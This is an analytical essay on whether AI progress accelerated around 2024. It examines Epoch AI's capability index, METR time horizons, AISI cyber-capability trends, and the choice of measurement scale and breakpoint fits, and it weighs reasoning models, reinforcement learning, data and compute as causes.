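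The jump when reasoning models arrived depends much less on these choices. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the older line if that line starts at GPT-4, and 4.9 points above it if it starts at Claude 3 Opus. If extended to June 2026, the older line reaches 144 with the GPT-4 start and 151 with the Claude 3 Opus start, while the reasoning line is at 162. The later start therefore reduces the gap from 18 points to 11, and the jump accounts for nearly half of the gap instead of a quarter.

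The choice of starting date depends partly on what the analyst considers normal progress. An analyst who thinks the slow years before 2024 were typical should conclude that the pace of progress more than doubled, while one who thinks they were an unusual pause, perhaps while other companies caught up with OpenAI, should conclude that the growth rate rose by about a third, on top of a one-time jump. The data since 2022 contain only one such pause, so they can't show how common pauses are.

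### Whether a point is always worth the same

All of these ratios depend on the assumption that a one-point gain at 150 is as much progress as a one-point gain at 125. Lewis argues that there is no good reason to believe this. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. A test score can rank people or models without measuring how far apart they are. To say that progress sped up, an analyst needs a scale on which equal steps are equal gains in ability.

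The choice of scale can create a bend in the trend. Suppose the best model in one year answers half the questions on a test correctly, and the best score then rises by 10 percentage points a year.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Last gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 1.0 |
| Logarithm of the odds of success | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.0 |
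| Halvings of the error rate | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 2.32 | 3.1 |

All three rows are based on the same test answers, but the pace of progress is steady in percentages, doubles in log-odds and triples in halvings of the error rate. Converting the last row to percentages would remove the speedup.

The best row depends on the use. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent may matter most because a system with a higher error rate is useless. But in scientific research, an AI that succeeds only occasionally could already be transformative, and a higher success rate would add less.

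Ho and colleagues use an S-curve to relate capability to benchmark scores, and this curve determines the spacing of the ECI. On it, going from a benchmark score of 27% to 50% is as large a gain as going from 73% to 88%. Lewis considers the curve's exact shape a fairly minor issue. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a somewhat different curve would not change the broad picture.

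Lewis worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in difficulty and steepness. There is no obvious reason why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks should all depend on general ability in the same way. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the results would determine only the order of the models, which isn't enough to measure a rate of progress. A company that released a hundred small upgrades in six months would seem to move up the ranking far faster than one that released a single model as good as the last upgrade.

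The problem also affects single benchmarks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) uses the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more problems. The score would rise by the same amount whether the model had become much better at mathematics or had learned one technique that 60 similar problems require.

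### One change in four units

The unit also has a large effect in real data. GPT-4 came out 464 days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 413 days before GPT-5. The table gives the ratio of progress per day in the second period to progress per day in the first. The scores come from Epoch AI's December 2025 data, which include METR's results on its old task suite, but Epoch AI did not calculate the ratios.

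| Unit | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Second rate ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the time horizon since GPT-4 | 0 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Average score on METR's tasks | 36% | 48% | 70% | 2.1 |
| ECI points | 125.8 | 130.0 | 150.0 | 5.3 |
| Time horizon in minutes | 5.4 | 18.7 | 137 | 10 |

Progress was faster in the second period in every unit, but the speedup ranges from less than twofold to tenfold. All four figures are high because the first period includes the flat year after GPT-4. That can't explain why they differ, since every row uses the same models and dates. The first and last rows even use the same measurements and differ only in whether a logarithm is taken. Some of the difference between the ECI and METR results may come from the tests themselves or from measurement error, as the interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon runs from 9 to 34 minutes.

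Over a longer period, whether progress sped up at all can depend on the unit. OpenAI released GPT-3 about 34 months before GPT-4, and GPT-4 about 29 months before GPT-5. Lewis recalls that on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which would make progress about 2.3 times as fast in the second period. But many people were less impressed by the second step. If it was half as large as the first, progress slowed by about 40%. METR's time horizon doubled 5.2 times in the first step and 4.7 times in the second, so by that measure the pace hardly changed.

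Ho and colleagues suggest two reasons why their scale doesn't match people's impressions. OpenAI and others released many notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the progress in small steps, and the estimates for the earliest models use very few benchmark results. Lewis thinks the index's intervals mostly result from its assumptions and need not match anyone's sense of how impressive a model is. METR's figure for GPT-3, a horizon of about 9 seconds, is also weak because it was measured on very short tasks that have little in common with the tasks that distinguish recent models from one another.

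### Anchoring the scale to something outside it

One reply to Lewis is to use a unit with a meaning of its own, such as time. An hour is the same length at both ends of the scale, and zero hours means no time. Vaintrob is sceptical of most benchmark scores but less so of time horizons, because they estimate a real quantity. METR describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, or work that one person would have to do in sequence. Bundling short tasks together therefore doesn't easily inflate it. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them at once.

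Equal increases in hours of human work may not be equal steps in ability. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If every minute counted the same, this routine upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that, so analysts count doublings instead, which is also a choice of scale.

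That choice has some support. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and studies of how long people take to answer test questions also suggest this. If so, each doubling of the time horizon represents a roughly equal gain in ability, and a shorter doubling time means that ability is growing faster. The lowest ratio in the table of four units, 1.8, would then be the most appropriate one to use.

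Time horizons may be only loosely related to a model's usefulness. Lewis notes that while horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's studies went from finding that AI slowed software engineers down by 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by 20%. Lewis thinks economic measures have the fewest problems, since money is already the unit people care about, but they respond late and depend on prices, habits and how quickly businesses adopt new tools.

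Another reply is to judge a scale by whether straight lines on it predict later results. The ECI has done well on this test since 2024. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models forecast GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 almost exactly. This is a good reason to forecast with the index, but it doesn't show that ability itself sped up. An analyst could straighten the December 2025 series by counting each point above 129, where its two lines meet, as 0.54 of a point. One straight line on the new scale would then make the same forecasts as the two joined lines on the old one.

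The change of slope matters to forecasters whatever caused it. A forecaster who extended the earlier line of the December fit would have predicted GPT-5's score about fourteen months too late, and could have found this error without knowing how much ability a point on the index represents. The claim that this index started to rise faster in 2024 is therefore better supported than the claim that AI ability did.

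The bend is also unlikely to be simply a product of the S-curve. In reply to a reader of the essay, Lewis guessed that the speedup would remain if another common curve were used, and would shrink only mildly if each model were scored only on benchmarks older than the model. The second test would be worth running because it would remove any effect of new benchmarks that suit the newest models. Lewis would treat a bend that remained as weak confirmation, but its disappearance as strong evidence against the speedup.

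### Whether other subjects sped up

METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons in follow-up work on subjects outside its main task suite. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Models' horizons can be shorter in one subject than in another and still grow at the same rate. Suppose horizons in some subject are always a hundred times shorter than on METR's tasks, a gap of 6.6 doublings. The subject would be about three and a half years behind if horizons double every 196 days, and about 19 months behind if they double every 89 days. If all subjects sped up together, the lagging ones would therefore reach a given horizon years earlier. But similar trends across subjects don't show that they all sped up in 2024, because few subjects have enough measurements from before 2024 to test this.

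The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity tasks with ten professional security experts. Time horizons doubled every 9.8 months when measured from 2019, but every 5.7 months when measured from 2024. By early 2026, the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert about three hours.

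The slope ratio is 1.7, which probably understates the change because the long average includes the fast recent years. The study is useful support for a speedup because its tasks differ from METR's, but it is not fully independent, since it borrows METR's method and METR's own suite also contains cybersecurity tasks. If models made little progress on security tasks in 2023, a series whose fast period begins in 2024 also has the same starting-date problem as the ECI.

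The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own series in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, based on tasks such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and breaking into websites. Experts attempted a little over a third of the tasks to set their lengths, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. AISI reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

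In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, also gives eight months as the doubling time in some areas. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

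AISI calls the change in its estimated doubling time, from 8 months in November to 4.7 in February, an acceleration. One unusual model can't explain the change, because leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But part of the change probably reflects how AISI made the estimates. If both had started in late 2024, the horizon would have had to double more than one and a half times in three months to shift the average that far. AISI has tested models since November 2023, so the 8-month estimate may well have included an earlier, slower period. In that case, the two figures would be evidence of a speedup around the arrival of reasoning models, and weaker evidence of one in late 2025.

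For comparison, AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's results at the same 80% standard, starting with o1-preview, and got 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. Cyber skills and general software skills have therefore grown at nearly the same pace since late 2024. Both series start too late to show the earlier pace.

The growth rate in AISI's series also depends on the limit on tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. Recent models gain the most from larger limits, so a higher cap would probably make the trend steeper. Without a cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. The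 longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

AISI also tests models on two cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the other, in 3 of 10. An earlier version had not completed the second range, so a company's progress doesn't always come with a new model name and release date. Two ranges are too few to estimate a time horizon, and AISI doesn't use them for that.

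In cybersecurity, as in programming and mathematics, a computer can usually check whether an attempt succeeded. Cybersecurity results therefore extend the evidence for a speedup to another technical subject, but reveal little about subjects such as writing, management or law. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. This gap in performance doesn't show whether progress also sped up on work judged by people. Only human ratings of models from before and after 2024 could show that.

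## Whether reasoning models caused the change

The best-fitting break in the ECI falls on 8 April 2024, 157 days before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September. Ho and colleagues point out that the break in their fit also comes several months before the rise of reasoning models. But they also note that every model to set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Either something else started the faster growth, or the fitted date is too early.

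### The date of the break in METR's data

A reanalysis of METR's time horizons, posted on LessWrong, also found an early break. Its author kept only the record-setting models, took the logarithms of their horizons, and fitted both a single straight line and two joined lines. The two lines had the better BIC, with the faster trend starting in about February or March 2024. They still did better when the author repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models.

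A commenter with long experience of such fits warned that the breakpoint is rarely stable, so the author published the spread of breakpoint dates from the reduced series.

| Percentile | Date of the break |
|---|---|
| 5th | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | late February 2024 |
| 50th | late April 2024 |
| 75th | early May 2024 |
| 95th | mid-May 2024 |

Only one fit in twenty puts the break later than mid-May, four months before o1-preview. The date is less certain than this suggests, because each fit drops a random fifth of the models, so any two fits share most of their data. For a simple estimate such as an average, the spread across such fits is only half the true standard error, and break dates are less statistically regular than averages. Korenblit, who refitted METR's data separately, also found a break in early 2024, with a slope more than seven times as steep after it. But two lines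 received only 64% of the weight in a Bayesian comparison with one line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

Epoch AI put the break in METR's data in October 2024, about half a year later than the LessWrong median. The date assigned to GPT-4o may explain much of the gap. Epoch AI's data file lists the model under the date of its November 2024 version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a longer horizon by then, so GPT-4o never counts as a record-holder. METR dates GPT-4o to May 2024, when its 9-minute horizon was a record, though a very modest one. Refitting the record-holders in Epoch AI's file puts the break in early October, which matches Epoch AI's result. Adding GPT-4o in May moves the best-fitting break to the summer.

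The apparent break also depends on the task suite. METR's revised estimates are lower for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and higher for GPT-5, which deepens the low point in May 2024. Two joined lines fitted to ten models that set records on those estimates meet on 13 May, the day GPT-4o was released. The LessWrong dates also cluster around then. None of the ten models was released between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they provide little evidence about the nine months in which reasoning models arrived.

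### How a jump can produce an early break

Two joined lines can't show a sudden jump, and fitting them to data that contains one tends to date the jump too early. The invented series below rises by 1 point per reading through the sixth reading, by 4 points at the seventh, and by 2 points per reading after that.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
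| Series | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Joined lines | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16.1 | 18.3 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 29.4 |

The best joined fit puts the break at reading 5.1. If the readings are three months apart, the break comes more than five months before the first model to benefit from the jump. The fit is never off by much more than a point, so ordinary measurement noise would hide the errors.

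When a trend jumps and steepens at the same time, a fit that forces the two lines to meet tends to date the break too early. If the true slopes are b before the jump and m after it, and the jump is J, the true lines cross J/(m − b) before the jump. The fitted break moves towards that crossing, but the data points in between keep it from moving all the way. For the two separate lines that Epoch AI fitted in September 2026, the crossing comes 4.7/(14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years before o1-mini, in early February 2024. A break in April 2024 is therefore about what one would expect if nothing unusual happened until September 2024. A real change of slope in April would give the same date, so the date doesn't rule one out.

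### What each explanation predicts

The date alone can't settle the cause, but the explanations also differ in what they imply for models that don't write out long reasoning.

| Explanation | Models without long reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning when answering | Stay on the old trend | Jump in September 2024, then gain more as they think for longer |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Speed up in code and mathematics, perhaps before September | Speed up as developers spend more on it |
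| Better training data | Speed up in the subjects developers target | Speed up in the same subjects |
| More training compute | Speed up in most subjects | Speed up by a similar amount |
| Recovery from the flat year after GPT-4 | Speed up in early 2024, then slow down | Follow the same path, without a separate jump |

The LessWrong author rejected two more explanations. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT, released in 2022, much too early to explain a break in 2024. The other was a secret technique, but one important enough to change the trend for good would probably have leaked by now. The author leaned towards long reasoning as the cause despite the mismatch in dates, and later added a graph with separate lines for models with and without it. The graph looked like good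 evidence for reasoning, though the author acknowledged that developers might have greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning at the same time.

### Models without long reasoning on the ECI

One objection to reasoning as the cause is that some non-reasoning models were already on the faster line before o1-preview. In the ECI this is weak evidence, because the two lines of the December 2025 fit separate by only 7 points a year. In late May 2024 they were less than a point apart, far less than the uncertainty of any score. Later models are a better test, so the table compares their scores in Epoch AI's December data with the older line, extended past April 2024, and with the faster one.

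| Model | Release | Older line | Faster line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 130.4 | 131.3 | 132.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 131.1 | 132.5 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 133.9 | 137.7 | 134.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 136.8 | 143.1 | 137.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.9 | 145.1 | 137.4 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 139.9 | 148.9 | 140.4 |

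Only Gemini 1.5 Pro is above the faster line, and its score seems to come mostly from a September version. For more than a year after the supposed break, the best models without long reasoning stayed close to the older line, as expected if reasoning models caused the change. An exception is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct, from September 2025, which scored 145.3, a little over a third of the way from the older line to the faster one. But its interval, 139.5 to 152.5, includes both lines.

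This result depends on the baseline. Compared with the flat year after GPT-4 alone, models without long reasoning did speed up in 2024.

### Reinforcement learning before long reasoning

Results on METR's tasks differ, mainly because of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the old task suite, the time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from 6.4 minutes with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 18.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and 29.6 with its October update. None of the three was a reasoning model, yet the horizon doubled every 107 days, almost exactly METR's rate for all frontier models since 2024 on that suite. The October update also had a longer horizon than the reasoning model o1-preview, which reached 22.2 minutes, though their confidence intervals overlap widely.

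Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for its time, and some people inferred that Anthropic had trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. If so, the same kind of training that later produced long reasoning could have sped up progress months before reasoning models arrived.

The dates allow for reinforcement learning to have contributed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier, between about January and April 2024. But he describes models from before the shift to reasoning as having only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, and he doesn't say how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. A small amount might have been enough, because he says developers were so early in scaling up reinforcement learning that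 spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains.

The ECI gives this explanation less support. Anthropic's best score rose by 7.4 points in the 233 days from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, and by 7.5 points in the next 236 days, up to the October update. Anthropic's general pace was therefore steady while its horizon on METR's programming-heavy tasks grew quickly. Either early reinforcement learning or more programming in the training data could produce that pattern. OpenAI's horizon barely grew until the company had reasoning models. It rose from 8.6 minutes with GPT-4 in November 2023 to 9.2 with GPT-4o, then to 39 with o1.

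### Training data and compute

Better data should help both reasoning and non-reasoning models, especially on the kinds of tasks developers focus on. This effect could plausibly appear in METR's task suite. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on many machine learning and cybersecurity problems. The post counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the strongest models at the end of 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

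DeepSeek-V3 had a much longer time horizon than GPT-4 (18.5 minutes against 5.4) without long reasoning and, by Epoch AI's estimates, with about a sixth of the training compute. Better data and more efficient methods must account for most of that gain. But both had been improving for years before 2024, so they could explain a break in the trend only if they began improving faster at about that time. Developers don't publish enough about their data to check whether this happened.

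Total training compute is the easiest explanation to test, but it accounts poorly for the change. The figures below combine Epoch AI's compute estimates with METR's old time-horizon estimates.

| Step | Time | Growth in training compute | Doublings of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 68-fold | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 3-fold | 4.7 |

The estimate of GPT-5's training compute could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but even a tenfold increase would be far smaller than the earlier one. xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 by these estimates, yet had a shorter horizon. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored nearly 13 points higher on the ECI than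 GPT-4.5, which came out little more than five months earlier. At their fastest measured rate, models without long reasoning would have gained at most 5 points in that time.

The compute that developers used for reinforcement learning grew quickly, as did the compute that models use when they answer. Growth in these two uses of compute may well have driven the change, but that would make it part of the first two explanations rather than a competing one.

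### Recovery from the flat year

If growth merely caught up after the pause that followed GPT-4, we would expect an early break. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* interprets METR's 80% horizons at least partly this way. In the commenter's view, the horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly because of reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after o3, but at a higher level.

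METR's old estimates fit a simple recovery to the earlier trend surprisingly well until the middle of 2025. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the time horizon doubled every 198 days. At that rate, it would have reached 115 minutes by the release of GPT-5, and METR measured 137. The revised estimates fit much less well, since the same calculation predicts 52 minutes and METR measured 214. Both predictions also depend on GPT-3's horizon, which is a weak starting point.

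A recovery to the long-run trend can explain some of the contrast between 2023 and 2024, and perhaps the early date of the break, but not the two further years of fast growth. Growth should have slowed once models were back on the trend, but the ECI record kept rising at a nearly constant rate until mid-2026, and METR's horizons moved well above the old trend. Recovery also doesn't explain why models with long reasoning score so much higher than similar models without it.

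### Switching reasoning on and off

Comparing two versions of one model avoids most of these problems with dates. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times its actual pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score. It does this by fitting an S-curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of a family of models. For o1 compared with GPT-4o, the gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

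Users can switch long reasoning off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain from reasoning training can be estimated separately from the gain from longer thinking. Epoch AI assumes that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The total gain was about tenfold, though it could be anywhere from 1 to 100 times. Training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of roughly 3, and the two factors multiply.

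However, even with its long reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers. A later analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum used the same data to estimate how well the two models would do with answers of equal length.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
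|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

According to these figures, most of the benefit appears only when the model thinks for longer. But reinforcement learning taught it to use the extra thinking, so neither would have achieved much alone. No way of dividing the credit between them is fully satisfactory.

A longer output also doesn't always mean that a model succeeded because it used more computation. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger tasks naturally take more work, for people as well as for AI. It suggests that most progress in 2025 did not come from spending more relative to the cost of human labour. A LessWrong analysis of METR's runs supports this. It found that since 2024, horizons have doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether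 or not spending on each task is capped, even at 1/32 of what a person would cost. Models can still reason at length under such a cap, so the result is evidence against rising spending as the cause, but not against reasoning itself.

This kind of comparison explains a difference in performance at one point in time. Explaining a steeper trend would require the same comparison across several generations of models. Public trend data don't allow this, because each release usually changes the base model, the data, the reinforcement learning and the length of reasoning all at once, and adds only one data point.

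A developer could separate them by taking base models from 2023, 2024 and 2025 and giving each the same reinforcement learning, while keeping a copy of each without it. The developer would then test every version with short and long limits on output. If the copies without reinforcement learning improved at a steady rate while the gap between the versions widened, the new training would explain the steeper slope. If improvement sped up in the copies without reinforcement learning, the cause would lie in the data or in pretraining.

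Outside researchers can compare only a few released pairs of models with and without reasoning training, and these pairs seldom isolate its effect. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reasoning training to V3, and on METR's old tasks the time horizon rose from 18.5 minutes for V3 to 26.9 for R1, about half a doubling. But DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the gain from reasoning training.
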